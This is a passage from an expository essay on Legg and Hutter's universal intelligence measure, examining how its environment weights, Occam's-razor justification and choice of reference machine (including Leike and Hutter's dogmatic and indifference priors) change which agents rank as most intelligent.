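Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect what happens next. His environments are finite-state machines that never return to an earlier state, and machines with the same number of states have equal weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs each machine with another that differs only in the reward it gives for one action in one state. An agent reaches that state at most once, so it can't learn from earlier observations which of the two machines it is facing. Hibbard notes that the physical universe probably never repeats a state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

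Bruce Edmonds used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes a uniform weighting of environments, which they don't use. They are right, and no uniform weighting exists over infinitely many environments. They add that somebody might find a more general theorem that limits every computable agent, though not AIXI. They would take such a theorem as a sign that their definition was too broad, but they knew of none.

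However, this reply makes the players' ranking depend on the weights. In the guessing game, suppose that the two sequences with no change of colour each get a quarter of the weight, and the other six share the remaining half equally. The player who expects repetition now averages 1.83 points, and the player who expects change averages 1.17. If we give the larger weights to the two alternating sequences instead, the players swap scores, although neither has changed how it plays. The weights therefore determine what counts as intelligent play, so the definition is only as well justified as the choice of weights.

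Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Many weightings meet this condition. The only other mathematical requirement is that the weights approach zero as complexity grows without limit, because the weights of infinitely many environments must have a finite sum. The weights could still rise with complexity for the first million bits. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor must choose among weightings, since *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives $2^{-K}$ as just one example of a weight that falls as complexity rises.

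One advantage of $2^{-K}$ is that, compared with any weighting a computer can calculate, it gives every environment at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the other weighting gives it. In this sense it is the most inclusive choice, though the fraction may be tiny.

### The case for Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter justify the weights with two examples, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and their banknote game. In both, they consider the intelligent answer to be the one that fits the simplest hypothesis, even though that answer is fatal in the game. Simple environments must count for more if the measure is to reward such reasoning on average.

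The number sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. The right answer is 10 because the people who write intelligence tests choose simple rules. The C-Test's letter-sequence questions are likewise designed so that each has one explanation much simpler than the alternatives. Someone who does well on such questions may be applying a universal principle of reasoning, or may just understand how test-writers think.

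Hibbard also points out that a program in Solomonoff induction is a possible answer, whereas a program in the score is a question put to the agent. Occam's razor favours short answers, but one could argue that harder questions deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes that short programs turn up more often when one generates programs at random. This matters if the weights should reflect how likely an agent is to meet each environment.

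In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely, a view they kept when they revised the paper in May 2026. In their view, people differ enormously in what they call simple, and nature contains both simplicity and complexity. For example, elementary particles make up molecules and galaxies, and individual people make up families and nations.

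Hibbard (2015) is more optimistic in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Scientific laws govern our world, and a program that states a law once and applies it everywhere is shorter than one that lists each observation separately. An agent that looks for short programs is therefore looking for laws. This is a good reason to prefer short explanations in a universe like ours. It is a much weaker reason to give simple environments the most weight in the score, because the very shortest programs describe environments such as an endless row of zeros, which resemble our world less than the environments many longer programs describe.

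A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Dominitz and Manski give the example of surveys that some people don't answer. Suppose 60% of people respond, and their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, average 0.5. The average for everybody could be as low as 0.3, if the others would all have answered 0, or as high as 0.7, if they would all have answered 1. Surveying more people doesn't narrow this range if the response rate stays the same. Researchers often assume that the people who don't respond resemble those who do, which gives exactly 0.5. Dominitz and Manski say this assumption's simplicity gives it a surface appeal, but the survey provides no evidence for it. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't help either, since it limits only the errors in predicting data that eventually arrive.

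### Does Solomonoff's theorem justify the razor?

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and its total error is finite whenever a computable source generates the data. In 2016 the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg rejected the inference from this result to the claim that favouring short programs leads to the truth. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), he argued that such arguments amount to assuming that the source is, broadly speaking, computable, which undermines them as a justification of Occam's razor.

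The error bound helps to show why. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the total squared error in predicting a binary sequence is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

This bound depends on a hypothesis's starting weight, not its simplicity. Suppose one hypothesis needs 10 bits and another needs 100, and we swap their weights. The limit for the simpler one rises from about 3.5 to about 35, and the limit for the other falls by the same amount. Both limits are still finite, so the errors still shrink to zero. The guarantee holds because every computable hypothesis starts with a weight above zero, and a weighting that doesn't specially favor simple hypotheses can also meet that condition.

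Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts the approach with an established Bayesian view that any justification for inductive reasoning is relative to prior assumptions. On that view there is no universal prior, much as there is no universal learning method in machine learning. Real agents can use only computable approximations to the universal prior, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different approximations don't always converge on the same predictions. More data may therefore not remove the effects of an arbitrary starting point.

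The weights matter even more in the intelligence score than in prediction. A predictor revises its weights as evidence arrives, so a poor start often does limited damage. Because the score's weights are fixed, nothing an agent does can correct them if they undervalue some kind of environment.

Statistical learning theory offers a more modest argument for simplicity, which Dominitz and Manski find in a later paper by Sterkenburg. The argument is that a learner with few hypotheses is less likely to be fooled by luck. A useless rule for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall each day has about one chance in a million of being right 20 days in a row. If we test 1,000 rules, chosen in advance, and one manages this, it is probably not just lucky. With a trillion rules, nearly a million useless ones would pass the same test. Sterkenburg stresses that this reasoning doesn't assume the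 truth is simple. But it concerns how an agent should learn, not which environments we should test it in.

Legg and Hutter can still make simplicity part of their definition, as a decision about what to measure. They would then have to defend that decision by its results. They couldn't also claim that Occam's razor is independently known to be correct and that the score merely checks whether agents follow it.

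### Other ways to combine results

Even if everybody agreed on the weights, an average might not be the right measure of generality. Dominitz and Manski compare universal intelligence with other rules from decision theory. They say that almost all researchers would discard a dominated option, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse, but that no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining options.

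Universal intelligence uses the Bayesian rule, which is to weight the possible environments and take the average. The maximin rule chooses the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each environment, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. With three agents and two environments, the rules can disagree completely:

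| Agent | Simple environment (weight 0.9) | Complex environment (weight 0.1) | Weighted average | Worst result | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | **0.90** | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

Agent A has the best average, although it is helpless in the complex environment. Many people would call B or C more versatile.

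If we include every computable environment, though, the average has a major advantage, because it can still distinguish between agents while both rival rules rank them all equal. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. Others work like a combination lock, giving full reward for one long series of actions and none for any other. For each agent there is a lock it will almost certainly fail to open, so every agent's largest shortfall is practically 1.

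Dominitz and Manski would probably prefer a shorter list of environments. They suggest that intelligence is largely the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, without assuming things one doesn't know or ignoring credible information. They admit that this moves the vagueness from "intelligence" to "credible" and "realistic". Still, people value this ability in a good doctor or detective, who knows which possibilities to take seriously. Legg and Hutter have already chosen the possibilities and their weights in the formula.

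### How much simple environments count

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so we might expect a few simple environments to determine most of the score. Hibbard shows that, on any reference machine, finitely many environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of it. The weights add up to at most 1, so once we count enough of the largest, the rest can contribute very little.

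Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, claims that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those of up to 100 bits. The first half of the claim is true, because there are infinitely many environments and fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of up to 100 bits. Alexander doesn't prove the second half, and it isn't true in general.

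The difficulty is that the number of environments grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink. The machine has to be able to tell where a program ends, so a program of $k$ bits must carry information about its own length. This uses up about $K(k)$ bits and leaves $k - K(k)$ free. There are therefore roughly $2^{k-K(k)}$ environments of complexity $k$, and their combined weight is about

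$$2^{k-K(k)} \times 2^{-k} = 2^{-K(k)},$$

up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. For a typical $k$, $K(k)$ is only slightly more than the number of binary digits in $k$, and doubling $k$ adds little more than one bit. All the environments of 1,000 bits together thus weigh a little less than half as much as all those of 500 bits, although each one weighs $2^{500}$ times less.

Whole numbers can be written as programs in a way that guarantees each level $k$ a combined weight of at least some constant times $1/(k(\log_2 k)^2)$. As a rough estimate, if the weights followed this formula exactly from $k=2$ onwards, about 10% of the total would lie above 100 bits, 7% above 1,000 bits and 3% above a million. Getting the remainder below 1% would require including environments of up to about $4 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

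These percentages are illustrative, and on some machines 100 bits may be enough. But no computable formula that falls to zero gives an upper limit on the remainder, because some enormous complexities, such as $2^{1000}$ bits, are easy to describe, and the environments at those levels have far more combined weight than those at nearby levels.

The remainder may matter less for ranking agents than for the total. Most long programs are long because they contain arbitrary data, such as 1,000 random digits, rather than intricate rules. The agent faces a simple task with a lot of clutter if the data don't affect the reward, but almost every agent fails if they are the combination to a lock. Alexander could therefore be roughly right about which environments separate good agents from bad ones, but this would need a separate proof.

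Hibbard worries that a lucky early choice in a simple environment could add more to the score than skilful choices in a very difficult one. He proposes setting a minimum and a maximum program length, which leaves finitely many environments and allows the weights to rise with complexity. He would also write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, so that they resemble the physical world more closely. Hibbard thinks the measure should be less abstract in this way because our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world.

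### Complexity and difficulty

Giving long programs more weight would not necessarily make the test harder. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is complex but easy, because it always gives full reward. They suggest that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex.

By this standard, a simple environment can't be very difficult. Given a short description of an environment, a short program can search through the possible strategies until it finds a good one, so the environments that count most in the score all have short solutions. The rules of chess, for example, are fairly short, and so is the instruction to examine every possible continuation, which would play perfectly if a computer could ever finish.

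People who call chess difficult are thinking partly of the work involved, which program length does not measure. The C-Test uses a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time counts as one more bit. In one question, the test-taker has to find the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _. The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, and one moves forwards two letters at a time while the other moves backwards one letter at a time. The full sequence has a complexity of 12 on this measure, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j.

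José Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-Test, later proposed extending it to interactive tasks and weighting each task by the difficulty of its acceptable solutions. A tester could then measure performance at each level of difficulty and decide how much each level should count. This approach fits some of the definitions of intelligence quoted by Legg and Hutter better than their own weighting does, including Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" and Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments".

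Legg and Hutter keep to complexity because Occam's razor concerns models of the whole environment, including parts that have no effect on reward. A measure meant to reward the use of Occam's razor therefore has to weight environments by the complexity of the whole model. But difficulty is the more natural scale for someone who wants to know how hard a problem an agent can solve.

Weighting by difficulty would still require judgement. Somebody must decide what counts as an acceptable solution and how much weight each level gets, and with infinitely many levels the weights must still shrink eventually. This weighting also might not rank Deep Blue above the agent that can only predict endless zeros or endless ones. That agent would score nothing at the higher levels, but chess might add little to Deep Blue's score because it is only one of very many tasks at its level.

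### Tasks that matter to people

All these weightings give some credit for tasks that no person would want done. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI researchers should stop pursuing generality. In their view, evolution made humans specialists in the skills we needed to survive, and we seem general only because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but they consider him good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

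Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well at the vast range of tasks it covers. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and add that if a system divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share would approach zero.

This criticism repeats Edmonds's mistake. The theorem requires a uniform weighting, and the point about energy assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. But one learning method can serve many tasks, as in the simple agent that keeps a table of its past actions and rewards. A measure can also be useful even if nobody can reach the maximum score. The criticism would be fairer if Legg and Hutter had set that score as an engineering target.

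Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that humans are specialised. As Goldfeder and colleagues report it, the two men argue that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true. A person with endless paper and patience could carry out any computation, but we can infer little from this about how well someone with one lifetime would score across all computable environments.

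Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and also fill gaps where we are incapable. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, an emphasis it shares with Chollet's definition. But counting only "important" tasks is also a weighting, and they would have to defend it just as Legg and Hutter have to defend giving simple environments more weight.

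Genewein and colleagues anticipate the objection that an average over all computable worlds isn't relevant to ours. They accept that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks, but say AIXI must win eventually as the set of benchmarks becomes broader. They also allow that one could narrow the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". Narrowing it strictly would add strong assumptions and invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. For example, if every task of human interest put the reward behind the left of two doors, an agent that always opened the left door would beat AIXI, which would still allow for the reward being behind the right one.

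Genewein and colleagues also mention giving such tasks more weight without excluding the others. The error bound for prediction suggests that this would raise the bound for other tasks only slightly. Suppose that tasks of human interest share half of the total weight, and the universal prior supplies the other half. Every computable hypothesis then keeps at least half its old weight, so its error bound rises by at most 0.35. For a task that takes 1,000 bits to describe but receives a millionth of the half set aside for human interests, the bound would fall from about 347 to about 7.

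Somebody would still have to decide which tasks people care about or will care about later, and the measure would then depend on human concerns. The highest-scoring agent would also change, to a version of AIXI that gave more weight to tasks of human interest from the start. The original AIXI would rank below it if their actions differed enough to affect their average reward.

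## How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

Someone who accepts the weights $2^{-K}$ still has to choose a reference machine, and Legg and Hutter admitted that this choice leaves some bias in their measure. Leike and Hutter later proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine ranks it almost at the top.

### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first reads a translator, much as an interpreter lets one computer language run inside another. Suppose that machine $U$ needs a translator of $c$ bits to run programs written for machine $V$. The shortest program for an object $x$ on $V$, with the translator in front of it, then also produces $x$ on $U$, so

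$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with $U$ and $V$ swapped, usually with a different constant. This result is called the invariance theorem. The constant depends on the two machines but not on $x$, so if an object takes a billion bits to describe, a translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually regard the choice of machine as mostly unimportant, and prove only theorems that hold for every choice of machine.

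The constant can be enormous, however. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives the example of a string that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for the string, so it gives it a prior probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The paper then defines a second machine that prints the string if its program is a single 0. If the program begins with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half. It needs one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

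### Prediction recovers from a bad language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words in 1955. He called something "grue" if it is green and people have already observed it, or blue and they have not. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the next emerald. Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a language treats as basic, since someone who grew up with "grue" would need a longer phrase to define "green".

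The philosopher Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates the puzzle in terms of programs. Two short lines of Python can print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a counter and a second loop. Someone who measures simplicity by the length of Python programs will therefore expect another zero after ten zeros. But another language could have a basic command for "ten zeros, then ones", and someone who measured simplicity in that language would expect a one.

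Müller's trick gives us such a language. On the new machine, the program 0 prints ten zeros and then ones forever, while any program that begins with 1 runs the rest of its code on the ordinary machine. Suppose the ordinary machine gives ten zeros a prior probability of 0.1. After ten zeros, the program 0 has a weight of 0.5 on the new machine, and all other programs consistent with those zeros have a combined weight of 0.05. The next digit is therefore a one with a probability of at least about 91%. If it is a zero instead, the program 0 is ruled out, and the two machines make identical predictions from then on.

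Solomonoff's error bound generalizes this. Changing the machine raises the bound by at most about 0.35 for each bit of the translator, so a 1,000-bit translator adds at most about 347 to the bound on total error over an infinite sequence. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Somebody could build a language that assigns high probability to the change after a thousand digits, or a million. Neth concludes that we still have no argument for expecting the next emerald to be green after any finite number of green ones.

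Even an ordinary machine gives some probability to a change like this. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that after $n$ ones in a row, Solomonoff induction assigns a zero a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability is slightly higher after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program that changes at a round number is shorter. These probabilities are normally tiny for large $n$, but a language that Neth calls "gruesome" makes one of them large until the data contradict the predicted change.

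### The ranking of agents does not recover

The same trick works on environments. Suppose that AIXI, on the ordinary machine, begins by going left. On a new machine, the program 0 describes an environment that gives full reward to any agent that begins by going right and no reward to any other agent. Programs that begin with 1 again run on the ordinary machine. The left-right environment has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than one half. The original AIXI therefore scores below 0.5 and an agent that goes right and then does nothing scores above 0.5, so a one-bit translator is enough to reverse their order.

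One more zero ruled out the misleading program in the sequence of digits, but no further data can reduce the weight of the left-right environment, because the score's weights are fixed. The invariance theorem implies that changing machines can't lower an agent's score by more than a factor of $2^c$, but this guarantee is weak. With a 10-bit translator ($c = 10$), an agent that scored 0.9 on the old machine is guaranteed only about 0.0009 on the new one.

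AIXI revises its weights, but it may not recover from a bad machine the way Solomonoff induction does. Its evidence depends on its actions, and a bad machine can lead it to avoid the actions that would correct those weights. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The proof, in his earlier work with Hutter, constructs two misleading priors.

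### The indifference prior

The first prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at each step. On Leike and Hutter's machine, every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. The program receives the button the agent pressed if the bit for that step is 0, and the other button if it is 1.

All patterns of $m$ bits have equal weight, so whichever button the agent presses, each button is equally likely to reach the program. The agent can't learn the pattern, because the bits for past steps contain no information about the next bit. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. Every agent also has the same universal intelligence on this machine, so every agent has the maximum.

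Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The theorem also stops applying if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

### The dogmatic prior

The second prior also works for agents that live forever. It makes AIXI follow almost any policy we choose by assigning a high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any deviation from that policy.

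Let $\pi$ be a policy that a computer can follow, and let $\xi$ be the ordinary universal mixture of environments. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent deviates from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives no reward from then on. They then choose a machine whose prior mixes the two environments and gives $\xi$ only $\varepsilon$ times the weight of $\nu$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

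Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1/1024, and measure value on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof then takes five steps:

1. AIXI starts with a probability of 1024/1025 for $\nu$ and 1/1025 for $\xi$.
2. While AIXI obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it might observe, so no observation can change these odds.
3. Disobeying is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so overall it is worth at most 1/1025.
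4. Continuing to obey is worth the same under both, namely whatever $\pi$ can expect to earn in the ordinary mixture.
5. AIXI will therefore obey for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1/1024.

For any $\varepsilon$, disobeying is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. So AIXI disobeys only if obeying has become almost worthless.

In the biased version of Legg and Hutter's coin game, guessing "two" wins 81% of rounds and guessing "one" wins 18%. Suppose the dogma is always to guess "one". AIXI will see two heads come up in most rounds and correctly predict that this will continue. It will still guess "one", because 0.18 is far more than 0.81/1025, or about 0.0008. It never guesses "two", so it never gets the win that would show it the threat was empty.

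Leike and Hutter describe a worse failure, in which AIXI predicts binary digits less accurately than an agent that guesses at random. AIXI earns a reward for each correct digit, but the dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, so AIXI also gets only one in three. When AIXI has to choose between several slot machines, a suitable dogma can keep it playing any given machine that pays something.

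An agent that looks only one step ahead still succeeds at prediction. Leike and Hutter attribute this to the agent being too short-sighted for the threat to deter it. Bayesian agents also approach optimal behaviour if they plan further ahead as they get older and consider only a standard class of environments in which no mistake is permanent. The threat works on AIXI because it also considers environments with permanent punishments.

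### Almost any agent can come top

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that an agent's score means little unless we specify the machine. One of their results is that some versions of AIXI are stupid. On the ordinary machine, some computable policy scores very close to the minimum, because a large enough lookup table can copy the agent that minimises reward. If we build AIXI on a machine that makes this policy its dogma, AIXI will follow the policy for long enough that its score on the ordinary machine is also close to the minimum.

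We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. The left-right environment had half the weight in the earlier example, but Leike and Hutter's proof shows that we can give it 99.9% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that begins by going right scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. On this machine, the policy is AIXI's dogma, so AIXI acts almost exactly as the policy does. The AIXI built for the machine has the highest score there, so the policy must score almost as high. This holds for Deep Blue's policy, for one that always predicts another zero, and for Leike and Hutter's own example, an agent that does nothing.

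Pareto optimality doesn't weight environments, so it doesn't depend on the choice of machine. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents.

No agent B can beat another agent A in this sense. If the two earn different rewards in some environment, they must act differently after some history. We can write a program for an environment that first plays out that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent does what A would do next, and no reward ever again if it doesn't. A does better than B there. The program only has to store one finite history and one action, so it exists even if no computer could run A. Every agent is therefore Pareto optimal whichever machine we choose,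 so Pareto optimality doesn't count in AIXI's favour.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality results are all either trivial or subjective. Later work accepts this problem. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the dogmatic prior to illustrate how a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

### Neth's dilemma

Prediction at least seemed safe, since different machines eventually agree. Neth argues that even this defence has a cost.

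One familiar objection to Solomonoff induction is that it is subjective, because the prior depends on the machine. Defenders reply that the predictions converge. A 1962 theorem says that two predictors almost surely come to agree as they see more data if they give zero probability to exactly the same events, and Solomonoff priors on different machines meet this condition. Another familiar objection is that no computer can run it. Defenders reply that computers can approximate it, for example by searching for short programs only up to a time limit. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies at once, because the computable approximations may not converge.

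The argument uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a binary sequence by repeatedly computing which digit is more likely to come next according to the predictor and writing down the other one, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the digit that actually comes more than a 50% chance, so it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Unlike Solomonoff induction, every computable predictor therefore rules out some computable sequence from the start.

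Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the 1962 theorem no longer applies. For example, one predictor might treat every digit as a fair coin toss while another is certain that every digit will be zero. If Putnam's construction writes a zero whenever the odds are even, the sequence that defeats the first predictor is the endless zeros that the second expects. After a million zeros, the first still assigns a probability of 50% to the next digit being zero, and the second still assigns 100%. Neither is a serious attempt to approximate Solomonoff induction, but Neth cites a general result that if two predictors differ in what they rule out, at least one must assign some chance to shared evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

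Neth considers two possible solutions. The first is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. The second is for someone to say that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that they use the approximation only to work out and report them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that a person or a machine can have uncomputable probabilities.

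This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal method of prediction that a machine could use. It is less serious for universal intelligence as a definition, because Legg and Hutter already accept that nobody can compute the score, so they can choose the uncomputable side of the dilemma. But the convergence that comes with that choice helps them little, because it applies only to predictions and doesn't change the weights in the score.

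### The search for a natural machine

One reply to all these results is that no sensible person would choose such machines, but this defence works only if we can say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, and Legg and Hutter reported that natural choices make little difference to the order of their simple agents.

Müller tried to do this mathematically, starting from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. A universal machine fed random bits may, after reading some of them, behave exactly like a different universal machine, and after a few more, like another. If it imitated each machine for a fixed share of the time in the long run, we could use these shares as the machines' probabilities and average over all machines to get a prior that doesn't depend on any one of them.

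This would work well for Müller's two machines. Switching from the machine that favours the million coin tosses to the ordinary machine takes one bit, but switching back takes about a million, so the process would spend nearly all its time on the ordinary machine.

Over all universal machines, however, Müller proved that no long-run shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of machines, each a slightly modified copy of the one before, which he compares to a computer virus. The process moves from the $i$th machine to the next with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, so leaving the chain becomes less and less likely. The chance that the process never leaves is

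$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \times \cdots \approx 0.29.$$

Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller shows that if one set works, renaming the outputs of all its machines by a suitable rule gives a different set that works equally well. In his example, we can describe the state of a gas in a box by listing either the particles' positions or their velocities first, and each choice makes different descriptions short. Müller thinks that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail because of this freedom to rename things.

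His argument makes it very doubtful that mathematics alone can single out one machine, though it doesn't show that all machines are equally reasonable. Most programmers would say that Python is less contrived than a language with a special command for one particular million-digit string. But they would be relying on their sense of what is worth describing briefly, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on such judgments.

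Averaging over all universal machines with weights we choose is simpler, but it doesn't remove the choice of machine either, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves. Such an average is itself the prior of some universal machine, so choosing the weights is an indirect way of choosing a machine.

We could also pick a standard machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. A limit on translator length would exclude some bad machines. For example, if the agent lives for 1,000 steps, the indifference prior needs a 1,000-bit translator back to the ordinary machine. But Leike and Hutter calculate that 10 bits are enough for the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 1/1024$. The translator in the other direction has to specify the dogma, $\varepsilon$ and the ordinary machine,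 and can be short if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". In the left-right example, the translator back to the ordinary machine was only one bit long. A limit tight enough to protect the ranking would leave few machines to choose from besides the standard one.

### Adding exploration

The dogmatic AIXI never finds out that the threat is empty because it never disobeys, so another remedy is to make it explore. In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined an agent called BayesExp, which is AIXI with an extra exploration component. Let $V^*_t$ be the most that any agent could expect to earn from step $t$ onwards, given what has happened so far, and let $V_t$ be what BayesExp can expect. In every computable environment, and whatever the reference machine, the average gap between the two almost surely shrinks to zero:

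$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^*_t - V_t\right) \to 0.$$

Researchers call this property weak asymptotic optimality, and AIXI doesn't have it. The strong version requires the gap itself, not just its average, to shrink to zero, and no agent can achieve that in every computable environment.

Weak asymptotic optimality has two drawbacks, according to Leike and Hutter. First, an agent can achieve it by falling into a trap. If one of two doors leads to zero reward forever, an agent that opens it can do no better from then on, so the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward is zero. Second, the property requires so much exploration that BayesExp has to try actions even when it assigns a high probability to their being extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

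Exploration also doesn't stop the intelligence score from depending on the weights. It changes how an agent behaves, but we could choose a machine whose weights penalize BayesExp's first action as easily as one whose weights penalize AIXI's.

### A scale relative to a machine

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter defend Solomonoff induction by arguing that the choice of programming language matters only for short sequences, and that we can reduce its effect by giving the predictor our background knowledge before it starts. Their error bound for future predictions shows why this helps. Suppose a sequence repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on the total error is proportional to those million bits. Once the predictor has seen the image, the rest of the sequence can be described by a short instruction to copy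 it, so the bound on future errors is very small. Relevant background knowledge can similarly limit the errors caused by a poor choice of language.

This is a good defence of prediction, but it fails for the dogmatic AIXI. Even if AIXI read an entire library while it obeyed, the odds between $\nu$ and $\xi$ would not change, because both assign the same probabilities to everything an obedient agent could read. The defence also doesn't help the intelligence score, which weights the environments before any agent has learned anything.

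Leike and Hutter accept that we have to regard AIXI as a "relative theory of intelligence", though they say it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Each reference machine then has its own scale, with its own AIXI at the top.

Two reference machines can rank the same two agents in opposite orders of intelligence. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is also arbitrary, but it never changes which of two objects is warmer. Universal intelligence is more like a cost-of-living index, in which the order of the cities depends on the basket of goods. People can use such an index once they agree on a basket, and some baskets are clearly unreasonable, but mathematics alone doesn't determine the order of the cities.

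Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, partly agree with this view. They report that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but say that in practice it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They add that the choice could even be useful, because a different machine could give more weight to environments that matter in our world. As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximately universal predictor on it. They refer readers to a 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues for the open problems.

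Young's work gives this remedy some mathematical support. If we start with an average over all universal machines and update it on a collection of data, the result makes the same predictions as Solomonoff induction on some new machine. Training on data is therefore a way of choosing a language that suits the data. Young also proves that if a computable source generates the collection, the average extra error per item from not knowing the source shrinks to zero as the collection grows.

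This advice is sensible for building a predictor. But using it to choose the machine for the intelligence score would make the ranking of agents depend on which data people found interesting enough to collect. Legg and Hutter could then no longer say that the score involves no human judgement.

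## What happened when the definition was turned into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, but researchers have built tests that approximate it or use similar mathematics. If the formula captures intelligence, good approximations of it should rank people and familiar programs roughly as we would.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo designed the C-test in the late 1990s, before Legg and Hutter published their formula. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an example of complexity 14, in which the next letter after c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d should be d. The test's complexity measure includes running time and is computable, but it is slow to calculate. Finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs.

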